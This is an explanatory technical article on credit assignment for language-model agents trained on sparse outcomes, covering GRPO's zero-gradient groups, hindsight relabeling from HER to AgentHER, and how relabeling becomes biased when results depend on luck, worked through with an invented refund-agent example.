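# Hindsight relabeling and retrospective model grading of AI agents' real-world runs

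## Agent runs, sparse outcomes and the problem of assigning credit

Hindsight relabeling and retrospective grading are two methods for turning records of an AI agent's work into training data. An AI agent here is a language model that acts in a loop. It issues a command, search or message, receives a response, and uses it to choose the next action. A run is the full record of one attempt at a task, from the instruction through every action and observation to the result. Research papers usually call this a "trajectory" or "rollout". A deployment run comes from real work for a user, rather than from a simulator or benchmark.

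Agent runs can be long. In *When Every Rollout Fails*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on software-engineering tasks, one of which averaged 83.7 turns per run. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, puts the usual range for agents at 10 to more than 100 turns. Often the only feedback is the final outcome, such as whether the tests pass or the customer has the refund. Feedback that comes once per run or more rarely, and does not show which steps mattered, is a sparse signal. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action contributed to the result.

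### Some terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things and receiving scores. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the language model, so training it means changing the model's weights. The outcome is what is eventually known about whether the task succeeded, and the reward is the number assigned to that outcome for training, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.

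The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same situation. If an agent at some point in a task goes on to succeed 40% of the time on average, but 70% of the time when it checks the log file next, then checking the log file has an advantage of 0.3 at that point. Training raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. Developers can't observe these success rates directly. They see only whether each run succeeded or failed, recorded as a one or a zero, and the methods differ mainly in how they estimate advantages from those outcomes.

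Two kinds of training don't use advantages. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate example runs token by token (a token is a word or word fragment), so someone has to choose beforehand which runs are worth imitating. Preference training, most often direct preference optimization (DPO), takes pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

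Learning is off-policy when the runs come from a different policy than the one being trained, such as last month's version of the agent. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a model to solve mathematics problems, compares a model trained on correct solutions written by its starting version with one trained on correct solutions it wrote itself as training went on. The two did about equally well at first, but the second later did clearly better, presumably because the starting version's solutions looked less and less like anything the current model would write. Stored records of real work likewise become less similar to what the current agent would do as training continues.

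### Outcome-only training

The simplest use of a single verdict is to hand it to every step of the run. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced and that much agent training now uses, works like this. The current policy makes several separate attempts at one task. Eight is a common number: *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), on agents that work at a computer's command line, uses eight, with a yes-or-no verdict on each and no reward along the way. The algorithm then averages the eight rewards and subtracts that average from each run's own reward:

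$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of run $i$, $G$ is the number of runs in the group, and $A_i$ is the advantage that every token of run $i$ receives. The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the size of the advantages but not their sign.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives this from the general theory and shows why the credit is uniform. If the only reward arrives at the end and training does not discount it for delay, the reward still to come is the same at every step. The amount subtracted from it should vary, since that is the chance of success from the current situation. Older methods estimate this chance at each step by training a second network, often about as large as the policy. GRPO drops the second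 network to save memory and uses the group's average reward for the whole run, which approximates the chance of success from the start.

With eight runs the numbers come out as follows.

| Successes out of 8 | Group mean | Advantage of each successful run | Advantage of each failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

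The top row is the one that matters for hard tasks. Eight failures, which Hou and colleagues call an all-fail group, give a mean of zero, so each run's advantage is also zero. The gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights, is the sum over the runs of each run's advantage times the change that would make that run more likely. Every term is therefore zero, and the model learns nothing from eight attempts of perhaps eighty turns each. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, since the numerator is still zero. (Some versions add a term that holds the model close to an earlier version of itself, which can still move the weights but carries no information about the task.) Eight successes also give advantages of zero, but this is less of a loss because the agent can already do the task.

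If each run succeeds with probability $p$ and the $k$ runs in a group are independent, the chance that the group contains both successes and failures is $1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$. At a success rate of 2% and groups of eight, about 85% of groups contain only successes or only failures and so provide no gradient. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) calculates this figure for a model at its worst point in training.

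However, *Measure First, Then Allocate* (Tran, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that runs of the same task are not independent and tend to succeed or fail together. For a task with a 50% success rate and five runs, the formula gives a 94% chance of a mixed group, but the chance falls to 23% with the correlation fitted to the paper's data. The paper also found that in 85.2% of 92,706 groups of runs by tool-using agents, every run in the group received the same reward. One remedy, from *DAPO* (2025), is to discard such groups and keep sampling until the batch contains only mixed ones. This works as long as mixed groups turn up, but the discarded runs still use compute.

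Even a group of runs with mixed outcomes gives a coarse signal, because every step in a run gets the same advantage. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), which trains a dialogue model to ask for clarification, gives the example of a run with one useful question and one redundant question, which both get the same advantage. In Zhang's example, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

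The argument for outcome-only training is that these errors average out. A useful question should appear in more winning runs than losing ones, so its probability rises over enough runs, while the redundant question's probability is pushed up and down about equally. The argument has some support, since plain GRPO raised scores by 3.7 to 5.2 percentage points in all four settings Hou and colleagues tried, even with groups in which every run failed. But collecting enough runs takes a lot of time and compute when each run is long and has many steps that could have mattered.

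Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out another problem besides noise, which is that the group's average reflects prospects at the start of the task and is a poor guide to the middle. Suppose an agent has deleted the wrong table by turn 30 and then takes the most sensible step still available. GRPO compares that step with the success rate of a fresh attempt and penalizes it.

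### Why real work is harder

All of this requires that a developer can run the same task eight times. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate desktop and web software, describes the conditions for a fair comparison. Each attempt runs in its own sandbox, where it cannot affect the others, and all attempts have the same request, initial files and application state, checking program, and budget.

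An agent handles a customer's refund request only once. Eight attempts on the live account would mean eight refund requests, and the second attempt would start from an account the first had already changed. A deployment run is therefore a group of one in GRPO's terms, and its advantage is always zero because the group's mean reward is the run's own reward.

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) avoids this obstacle by replacing the group's average with a running estimate of how often the model has succeeded on the same prompt before, so the model can learn from one attempt at a time. On five hard mathematics benchmarks, the method beat GRPO by 3.4 points on average. However, its prompts come from a fixed set and are repeated, while most customers' requests are not, so a developer would have to pool requests that look similar and assume that they are. The method also still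 gives every token of a run the same credit.

A second obstacle is that nobody can return the world to an earlier state to try another action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the agent's changes to the outside world, which it can only partly undo. It can't unsend an email, for example. In a sandbox, by contrast, Hou and colleagues restore a snapshot from the middle of a failed run, try a different short sequence of steps, and let the agent continue to see whether it now succeeds. This is about the most direct test of whether a step mattered, but it is mostly impossible in deployment.

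Zhang proves that, without further assumptions, text logs may not be enough to determine even whether an action helped or hurt. For example, an agent that fixes website faults might restart the server in half its cases and clear the cache in the other half, choosing between them based on something the log doesn't record. The fault goes away every time. Restarting might have fixed every case, while clearing the cache worked only in the cases where the agent did it, or the reverse might be true. The records would be identical either way, so no method that uses only the records can distinguish the two possibilities, however many records there are. Anyone who scores the steps is relying on outside knowledge about servers and caches.

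The verdict on a run is also only one bit, which often arrives late and which the developer often has to infer. The company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on how real users respond to it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that each training cycle uses billions of tokens of user interactions, but the objective is still noisy and needs large batches before it shows progress. Few developers have that much traffic. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours, which keeps the data almost entirely on-policy. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer background tasks, but also clearer, because users will be judging a complete piece of work.

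### A refund that needs approval

In an invented example, a support agent must get a refund approved. It can file the finance form, which finance approves 90% of the time, or guess an account code, which gets the refund approved 30% of the time and otherwise gets the account flagged. It currently guesses in 900 of 1,000 runs.

| Action | Runs | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files the form | 100 | 90 | 10 |
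| Guesses the code | 900 | 270 | 630 (account flagged) |
| Total | 1,000 | 360 | 640 |

The agent succeeds 36% of the time but could succeed 90% of the time. Relative to the 36% average, filing the form has an advantage of +0.54 and guessing has one of −0.06, so outcome-only training with a pooled average pushes the agent in the right direction on average. However, each of the 270 lucky guesses still receives +0.64, and each of the 10 refused forms receives −0.36. A developer who fine-tunes only on the successful runs does worse, because three out of four of those successes are guesses.

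A thousand runs with one decision in each is also a very easy case for assigning credit. If the same thousand runs were spread over fifty kinds of request, with forty decisions per run, luck would be harder to average out.

### Two ways to get more from a run

Hindsight relabeling keeps a run's actions but replaces the original instruction with a hindsight goal, one that the run actually achieved, and then counts the run as a success. Suppose a user asks for the March invoices and the agent fetches the April ones. The run failed, but it still shows how to fetch the April invoices. Even a group of runs that all failed can yield training data this way. The method is better justified when actions reliably produce their results than when the results depend heavily on luck.

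Retrospective grading keeps the original goal and adds a score for each step. The judge, which is another language model or sometimes the same one, scores the steps of a finished run with the later steps and sometimes the outcome in view. A good judge could mark down a guessed account code even in a run where finance approved the refund, which a single outcome can't do. But seeing the approval might lead a poor judge to mark the guess up. A closely related method, *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) by Wang, Chen and colleagues, scores each action of a deployed agent from the user reply or tool output that comes right after it.

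Both methods add labels where the sparse signal provided none, and some of those labels will be wrong. Whether they add more error than they remove is still an open question. For the refund agent, the answer depends largely on how many of the 270 lucky guesses are labeled as good work, how many of the 10 refused forms are labeled as bad, and what the agent learns from 630 runs whose most obvious result was a flagged account.

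## Hindsight relabeling and the bias it has when luck matters

Hindsight relabeling is older than language-model agents. It spread through robot control after *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) used it to train a simulated arm on tasks where random movement almost never succeeds. The paper gives the example of a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. An ordinary learning algorithm learns little more than that the shot failed, but it could also learn from the fact that the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. The paper's method, usually shortened to HER, is still widely used. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) calls it the ubiquitous way to relabel goals when the reward is a yes or no at the end.

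### How Hindsight Experience Replay works

HER trains a policy that takes the current state and a goal as inputs. For a robot arm, the state might be the positions and speeds of the arm and a box, and the goal might be a target spot on the table for the box. The algorithm learns a Q-value, $Q(s,a,g)$, for each combination of state, action and goal. This is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then does its best to reach goal $g$. The policy favors actions with high Q-values.

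Correct Q-values satisfy a consistency condition called the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a,g) = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(s'\mid s,a)}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a',g)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state, $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of each next state, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Each training update moves the left side a little toward the right side, so the effect of a success at the end of a run spreads backward to earlier actions, one step at a time.

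The robot experiments use a reward of −1 for every step at which the goal is unmet and 0 once the agent meets it. If the agent never reaches the goal, every reward is −1, all actions look equally bad, and there is no success to spread backward. GRPO's all-fail groups run into the same problem. HER gets around it by storing extra records:

1. The agent attempts goal $g$, and the algorithm stores each step as a record of the state, goal, action, reward and next state.
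2. The algorithm picks one or more hindsight goals from what the run actually reached. In the simplest version it uses the final state.
3. It stores each step again with the hindsight goal in place of $g$ and recomputes the reward, so the step that reached the hindsight goal now earns 0.
4. It draws random batches from the store, with original and relabeled records mixed together, and updates the Q-values.

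The states and actions stay exactly as they were. Only the goal and the reward change.

A toy problem shows how much relabeling can help. The agent sees a row of $n$ bits and flips one bit at a time. Its goal is a randomly chosen row, and it gets $n$ flips. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an agent that flips at random will practically never reach the goal. Rewarding it for trying unfamiliar rows doesn't help, because there are too many of them. But in a five-bit version, an agent that started at 00000 and ended at 01100 has produced an example of how to reach 01100. A neural network can learn the general rule from enough such examples (flip the bits that differ from the goal) and apply it to goals it has never reached. A standard algorithm called DQN solved the problem for up to 13 bits (about 8,000 possible rows) without relabeling and up to 50 bits (about a quadrillion)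 with it.

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the robot arm on three tasks: pushing a box to a spot on a table, sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. An attempt succeeded if the object ended within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding. The base algorithm, a relative of DQN for continuous movements, solved none of the tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting new states produced some progress, but only on sliding. With HER, the same algorithm solved all three almost perfectly. On a physical arm, the lifting policy at first succeeded in only 2 of 5 trials because it couldn't handle small errors in the camera's estimate of the box's position. After retraining with about 1 cm of random error added, it succeeded in 5 of 5. Five trials is a small test, but the skill did work outside the simulator. A full training run took at least 160,000 simulated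 episodes.

Hindsight goals worked best when they were random states from later in the same run, with four or eight goals per step. No other way of choosing them came close to solving the sliding task. With four goals per step, 80% of the stored records are relabeled. Performance fell above eight because the original goals became too small a share of the data.

The paper also tried the obvious alternative to relabeling, rewarding the arm for getting the object closer to the target. The simple versions it tried failed on every task, with or without HER. In some cases the arm learned not to touch the box, because a clumsy push in the wrong direction earned a lower reward than doing nothing.

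### What the method assumes

For any given state, HER needs a way to find a goal that the state satisfies. This is trivial for a robot pushing a box, since the goal is wherever the box ended up, and Andrychowicz and colleagues consider the assumption that such a goal can be found not very restrictive. Matthews and colleagues point out that the assumption fits everyday goals less well, because many different states satisfy "wash up the dishes" and a single state can satisfy several goals. An office agent's run ends in some arrangement of files, messages and database entries, and someone has to decide which of the many true descriptions of it to use as the goal. When goals are written instructions, writing that description is a separate task.

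The algorithm must also be able to compute the reward for any goal it substitutes. That takes only arithmetic when the goal is to have a box within 7 cm of a given spot, but arithmetic can't determine whether a run would have counted as "resolve the complaint to the customer's satisfaction."

Hindsight relabeling also assumes that the goal affects only the agent's actions, not how the world responds to them. A box slides the same way wherever the robot is supposed to put it, but a person's response can depend on what they asked for. A user who asked for the March invoices and received the April ones will probably reply that they're the wrong ones, whereas a user who had asked for April would have said thanks. If a developer relabels the first run as a request for the April invoices, the record will contain a complaint about a task done correctly. To avoid this, the developer would have to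 cut the run off before the reply or rewrite the reply.

Hindsight relabeling requires off-policy learning because the agent chose its actions while aiming at the original goal and might have chosen others under the hindsight goal. Q-learning can use relabeled runs because a Q-value describes what follows from an action, no matter which policy chose it. GRPO compares the current policy's attempts at the stated task, so it needs some adjustment to use them.

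Within these limits, runs can be relabeled with more than the states the agent reached. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pinto and Abbeel, 2020) relabels them with whole reward functions, such as ones that trade off reaching a place against saving energy. The algorithm draws candidate tasks at random and assigns each run to the task on which that run beats the largest share of recent runs. A slow attempt at a fast delivery might be a good example of an energy-saving one. In simulated navigation and manipulation, this method achieved better final performance than the baselines with as little as a fifth of the interactions. It does require someone to write down the family of reward functions beforehand. The more recent *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stays closer to the original idea. When a robot policy fails at a task it cannot yet solve,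 the method trains it on the tasks it did accomplish, so that the progress carries over to the harder task.

### What goes wrong when outcomes depend on chance

Whether HER learns the right values depends on the role luck plays, which none of the four assumptions addresses. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) proves one result in HER's favor and one against it.

Their Theorem 2 shows that HER is unbiased in deterministic environments, where the current state and the action completely determine the next state. Unbiased here means that HER's updates on average push the Q-values toward what the Bellman equation requires. The proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other and that it sometimes tries every action. If there are finitely many states, the updates settle only at the correct Q-values. Bit-flipping is deterministic and simulated robot arms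 mostly are, which helps explain why HER does so well on them.

Theorem 1, by contrast, concerns any environment with finitely many states to which one action has been added. This action sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there permanently. HER overestimates the action's value for every goal, from every state in which the agent is not yet frozen.

Suppose a hotel has 100 rooms and a button that drops the agent into a random room and locks the door. Pressing the button gets the agent to room 42 only 1% of the time. But relabeling turns whichever room the agent lands in into the goal, so the relabeled records show the button working every time, for all 100 rooms. If 80% of the records are relabeled, and the agent presses the button equally often whatever its goal, then the button appears to reach room 42 about 80% of the time ($0.2 \times 0.01 + 0.8 \times 1 = 0.802$). Walking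 down the corridor might work every time, but it takes many steps, so after discounting it can easily look worse than the button.

Blier and Ollivier tested HER in a four-dimensional space where each move had a little random noise. HER learned to take the jump-and-freeze action every time, while Q-learning without relabeling learned to navigate the space. In six dimensions without the jump action, HER learned well, but plain Q-learning failed because it almost never came across a reward. A biased signal can therefore be much better than no signal, depending on how much of the outcome is luck.

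The bias is easier to pin down in symbols. The Bellman equation averages over next states as they really occur, with probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$. In a relabeled record, however, the goal comes from later in the same run, so it depends on which next state happened to occur. HER therefore averages over $P(s'\mid s,a,g)$, the probabilities of next states given that the run went on to supply $g$ as its hindsight goal. Schramm, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, use Bayes' rule to relate the two. Leaving out the terms for the original goal and the number of steps remaining, their result is:

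$$P(s'\mid s,a,g) = P(s'\mid s,a)\;\frac{P(g\mid s')}{P(g\mid s,a)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the run would supply $g$ once $s'$ had occurred, divided by the probability beforehand. For the hotel button and room 42, it equals 100 when the agent lands in room 42 and 0 when it lands anywhere else. In a deterministic environment only one next state is possible, so learning that it occurred doesn't change the probability. The fraction is therefore 1, and the bias disappears.

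Schramm and colleagues describe this as survivorship bias. If the shortest route to a goal crosses a square that has a 75% chance of stopping the robot permanently, only the runs that got across can be relabeled with a goal on the far side, so the square looks safe in the relabeled records. HER learned to take the dangerous route in their test and to run a red light in a driving simulation. Blier and Ollivier liken the error to hindsight bias in people, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff documented in 1975.

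### The refund agent again

Suppose a developer takes the support agent's 1,000 runs, all with the goal of getting a refund approved, and adds a relabeled copy of each, with the result as the hindsight goal. The copies of the 360 approved runs keep the goal "get the refund approved". The copies of the 630 failed guesses become successes at "get the account flagged", and the copies of the 10 refused forms become successes at "get a refusal". Every relabeled copy that still has approval as its goal is therefore a success.

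| Records counted under "get the refund approved" | Guesses the code | Files the form | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original runs only (the true rates) | 270/900 = 0.30 | 90/100 = 0.90 | 3.0 |
| Relabeled copies only | 270/270 = 1.00 | 90/90 = 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Originals plus one relabeled copy per run | 540/1,170 = 0.46 | 180/190 = 0.95 | 2.1 |
| Originals plus four relabeled copies per run | 1,350/1,980 = 0.68 | 450/460 = 0.98 | 1.4 |

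The two actions look equally good if only the relabeled copies are used. Adding the originals puts the better action ahead again, but its threefold advantage shrinks to about twofold. With four relabeled copies per run, the number that worked well for the robot arm, the advantage shrinks to 1.4 times.

With one decision per run, and the same number of copies of each run, the better action always looks better. But the size of the gap matters if the better action also has a drawback, such as a delay. Suppose finance takes a week to process a form, and the delay makes the approval worth only 60% as much as an immediate one. The form is then actually worth 0.54, and guessing is worth 0.30. With four relabeled copies per run, the form appears to be worth 0.59 and guessing 0.68, so the agent keeps guessing.

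The example also somewhat favors relabeling, because every run had the same goal. Records of real work come from many different requests, so they are more like the hotel example. Runs with other goals would occasionally end in an approved refund by luck, and relabeling would add those to the successes without adding any of the failures.

The relabeled copies of the 630 flagged accounts teach the agent how to get an account flagged when asked to. At best this is wasted effort, because no customer will ask for that.

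Some methods drop Q-values and imitate the relabeled runs. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) criticizes this approach for treating each run only as a good example of its new goal and ignoring the evidence that the same actions missed the old one. In the refund case, imitating relabeled runs has the same result as filtering for successes, since the agent imitates the 360 approved runs, three-quarters of which are guesses.

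Cutting guesses from 90% to 75% of runs still helps a little, and would raise the agent's approval rate from 36% to 45%. If the developer then collects fresh runs and filters again, the share of guesses falls to 50%, then 25%, because each round of filtering keeps the form at three times the rate of guesses. But imitating the same stored runs a second time leaves the share at 75%, so a developer who has only old records gets one round of improvement.

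### Corrections and what they cost

*ARCHER* (Lanka and Wu, 2018), an early correction, traces HER's bias to a different source, the policy's action probabilities. A relabeled record treats the action as though the policy would have chosen it under the hindsight goal, when the policy might have done something else. To compensate, *ARCHER* makes hindsight rewards numerically larger than ordinary ones, for example by halving the penalty on relabeled steps and doubling it on original steps. In two simulated tasks, an arm reaching for a target and a finger flicking a spinner, this sped up learning and the opposite weighting slowed it down, though in some of the tests plain HER caught up with more training. Reweighting does not correct the bias from luck, because in the refund table it multiplies both actions' scores by the same factor, and guessing still looks just as good relative to the form.

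The mismatch that Lanka and Wu describe doesn't bias Q-learning that updates one step at a time, which is why Theorem 2 can hold despite it. Wu and Chen (2023), in *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, show that the mismatch causes errors when an update sums rewards over several steps of an old run. They treat the bias from chance as a separate problem and avoid it by studying only deterministic environments. Language-model training often gives credit for a whole run at once, so the mismatch is likely to matter there even when chance doesn't affect the outcome.

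USHER, the method of Schramm and colleagues, corrects for luck with importance sampling. It weights each record to cancel the fraction in the formula above, so successes that owed a lot to luck count for less. Weights can't replace failures that are missing from the data, so the method also mixes in random goals, most of which the run did not reach. If the same weighting is applied to the refund records with one relabeled copy each, every approved guess gets a weight of 0.65 and every flagged one gets 1.3, which returns the apparent success rate of guessing to 0.30.

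Computing those weights, however, requires knowing how likely approval was after a guess, which is more or less what the agent was trying to learn. USHER trains its network to estimate such probabilities alongside the Q-values, which takes about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update. Extreme weights also make learning noisy, so USHER limits them. The limits that worked best keep weights between about 0.77 and 1.3. In the refund case, they would leave the estimate for guessing at 0.34, a little above the true value.

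USHER did better than HER on tasks where chance plays a part. A simulated robot throwing a ball to a target, with a 50% chance of wind on each attempt, succeeded 75% of the time with USHER and 55% with HER. In simulation, a wheeled robot navigating around an obstacle reached its goal almost every time with USHER and about half the time with HER. The physical version of that robot succeeded in 6 out of 10 trials with USHER and 4 out of 10 with HER, which is too few trials to show much. USHER matched HER on the deterministic arm tasks, so the correction seems to do little harm to performance when it isn't needed.

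Blier and Ollivier remove the bias by choosing the goal independently of the next state. One part of their update raises the value of whatever goal the agent just achieved, and another adjusts the value of an unrelated goal drawn at random. The two parts balance exactly on average. However, individual updates have higher variance, meaning they scatter more widely around the right answer, and in practice this was a serious problem. Their methods learned nothing on a box-pushing task that HER solves easily, and they failed in navigation problems with more than 15 dimensions, where HER still worked.

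Another way to keep the goal independent of the outcome is to learn about every goal from every step, whether or not the run reached it. Matthews and colleagues do this for speed and coverage, but it should also remove the bias, since a step that failed to reach a goal still counts against that goal. Their network outputs values for all 512 goals in a computer game at once and runs only 34% slower than one that learns about a single goal at a time. Making 512 copies of each record would have been 264 times slower than their method. However, someone must list the goals in advance and be able to check each one at every step.

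The refund agent doesn't need these corrections because it already has 360 approvals, and counting the original runs gives the right answer. Relabeling is more useful when the agent has never reached the original goal, but then there are no real successes to check the relabeled estimates against.

### How predictable is real work?

The bias depends on how much an action's result varies when the agent repeats it in the same situation. Renaming a file, editing a line of code or running a compiler on fixed inputs gives the same result each time, so relabeling is safe for these actions. Arithmetic is about the clearest case. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) relabels a wrong derivation with the result it actually yields, and reports faster learning and better final accuracy.

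Software work as a whole is less predictable, because tests fail intermittently, websites change, and other people edit the same files. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) notes that running an agent again on a relabeled task need not reproduce the original run. The agent's own random choices can also make the runs differ, but only randomness in how the world responds causes this bias.

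Anything relevant that the agent can't see also counts as luck. Two refund requests might look identical to the agent when one of the customers is on a finance department watch list. Finance may be following a strict rule, but from the agent's position the result is a coin flip. This is awkward for the corrections as well, because USHER's guarantee holds only if the agent's view of the situation contains everything relevant. (The wind in the throwing task broke that condition, and the method still beat HER.)

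Luck matters most in runs that depend on customers or markets. Suppose a trading agent is told to keep a client's portfolio steady but instead puts everything into one volatile share, which doubles. Relabeled with the goal "double the client's money", the run becomes a flawless demonstration. Runs in which the same bet lost everything get other labels, so they don't count as evidence against the bet as a way to double the money.

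A developer can avoid much of this bias by choosing hindsight goals that the agent controls. "Send the customer a correct invoice" is reasonably safe, but "get the customer to pay within a week" depends on the customer. For the refund agent, "submit a completed finance form" would be a sound hindsight goal for all 100 runs in which it filed one, including the 10 that finance refused. Training on those runs would make the agent better at filling in forms, but to teach it that forms get approved more often than guesses, the developer still needs the original outcomes, including the failures.

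## Relabeling failed runs of language-model agents

A language-model agent gets its goal as a written instruction, and the record of a run doesn't list the other instructions that the run would have satisfied. To relabel the run, someone has to find out what the agent achieved, write an instruction that fits, and check that the run satisfies it.

A calculator can do this for arithmetic, but most office work has no equivalent tool. *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and Strub, 2019) trained a network on an agent's past successes to write the instructions that its failed runs had satisfied, but this method can't relabel failures until the agent has had some successes. Current language models can describe a run without that training, so recent methods prompt one to do so.

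### From failed run to training example

Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, describes a complete pipeline that turns stored failures into fine-tuning data without running the agent again. Ding's example is an agent that searches seven suppliers and finds one just above the user's price cap. The run failed, but the comparison itself was complete and correct. To fill in the details, suppose the user wanted packing boxes for under $500 and the cheapest supplier charged $520. The pipeline has four stages:

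1. A failure detector sorts the run into one of six types, here a constraint violation. It discards runs that observed nothing useful and runs with major errors, such as invented observations. The others get a weight between 0.3 and 1, which sets how much they count in training.
2. An outcome extractor lists what the run achieved, using only facts that appear in the observations: seven suppliers, seven prices, and a lowest price of $520.
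3. A relabeler (the model gpt-4o-mini) writes a request that would make the run a success, such as "Compare box prices from seven suppliers and tell me the cheapest." The request must sound natural and be about as complex as the original. A second judge from a different developer, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then compares the request with the run. Each model gives a confidence from 0 to 1, and both must reach a threshold, for which 0.5 worked best. The relabeler gets up to three attempts.
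4. A program pairs the new request with the unchanged run and saves the pair for training.

The training includes imitation and DPO, the preference method. Each DPO pair contains the same run twice, once under the new request (preferred) and once under the original (rejected). The training data therefore records that the run missed its first goal, which plain imitation of relabeled runs discards. But the usual derivation of DPO compares two answers to one prompt, so that a term depending only on the prompt cancels out. Here the prompts differ, so the term remains. The supplier run also illustrates a practical drawback. If no supplier was under the cap, it was right to search all seven and report that none qualified. Training on the DPO pair makes the whole search less likely under the original request, when only the final answer needed to change. The pairs do help on average, since leaving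 them out lowered performance by 2.5 percentage points.

### Results on web tasks

Ding tested the method on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on replicas of common types of websites, such as a shop and a code-hosting service. GPT-3.5-turbo, deliberately chosen as a weak model, produced 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs on 612 of the tasks, and the other 200 were reserved for testing. The pipeline accepted 2,144 of the failed runs. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

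| Training data | Success on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| The 3,000 failures with their original instructions | 13.9% |
| The 500 successes only | 17.8% |
| Failures relabeled with random instructions | 20.4% |
| Successes plus failures relabeled by AgentHER | 26.5% |

These models are old, and 26.5% is a poor score by late-2026 standards, so only the comparisons are of interest. The equal-volume control was training on the 3,000 failures with their original instructions. It gave worse results than training on the 500 successes, so the gain from AgentHER isn't just from having more runs to imitate.

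Failed runs paired with random instructions still beat successes alone by 2.6 points, about 30% of AgentHER's 8.7-point gain. Presumably the runs teach a weak model how to operate a website, whatever the stated goal. The remaining 70% seems to depend on the instruction matching the run. The match mattered even more in robotics. When *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* shuffled the hindsight instructions among groups of runs and changed nothing else, success at closing a microwave door fell from 94% to 0%.

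AgentHER improved all four models tested by 7.6 to 8.7 points over training on successful runs alone. Qwen2.5-7B also improved on ToolBench, a benchmark of software tools that it hadn't trained on, scoring 66.6% with AgentHER compared with 57.1% with successful runs alone, so it must have learned more than the layout of a few websites.

Relabeling all 3,000 failures took 26 minutes and cost $2.98, or about $0.0014 per accepted pair. This excludes the cost of producing the runs, but a developer with a deployed agent already has such runs.

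Repeating the process helped much less. In the second round, the newly trained model produced the failures, and success rose to 27.9%. A third round brought it to 28.2%. The share of failures that the pipeline accepted fell from 71.5% to 68.4% and then 66.0%. Ding attributes this drop to a better agent failing in ways that are harder to relabel. The gains probably also shrank because a model's own runs mostly contain things it can already do.

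### How much wrong labels hurt

Three doctoral students checked a sample of 137 accepted WebArena pairs and rated all but 4 of them (97.1%) valid. The sample is small, so the true rate of label noise could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 7%.

With only one judge, 10 of 169 pairs were invalid (5.9%). If the 137 pairs are a subset of the 169, as the counts suggest, the second judge removed 6 invalid pairs and 26 valid ones. The model trained with both judges had a slightly higher success rate, 26.5% against 25.7% with one judge. When the same model served as both judges, 4.4% of pairs were invalid and the success rate was 26.0%. Two different models therefore seem to filter pairs somewhat better than one model used twice, but these differences are close to the variation between training runs.

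Ding also removed other parts of the pipeline one at a time:

| Version | Label noise | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 2.9% | 26.5% |
| No DPO pairs | 2.9% | 24.0% |
| No weighting by severity | 4.3% | 25.0% |
| One judge | 5.9% | 25.7% |
| No failure detection | 7.5% | 23.8% |
| No confidence filter | 15.0% | 22.3% |

Without the confidence filter, label noise was five times as high, but the model kept about half of its gain over the 17.8% achieved by training on successes alone. This is decent evidence that relabeling can still help when a fair number of labels are wrong. However, removing the filter also changes how many and which kinds of runs are included, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise. The version with 5.9% noise also did better than the version with 4.3%, so noise can't be the only factor.

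Ding offers a formula for how much judge error the method can tolerate:

$$\text{gain} \;\geq\; p\,\Delta - (1-p)\,\varepsilon$$

Here $p$ is the share of accepted pairs that are valid, $\Delta$ is the gain that perfect labels would bring, and $\varepsilon$ is the most harm that bad labels could do, on the same scale. With $p = 0.971$, relabeling helps as long as the harm from a bad pair is less than 33 times the benefit from a good one. Ding calls this a plausibility argument and not a guarantee, and several of its premises are doubtful.

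The value of $p$ comes from the 137 pairs. With noise between 1% and 7%, the figure of 33 could be anywhere from 13 to 99. Even 13 would be reassuring if the other premises held.

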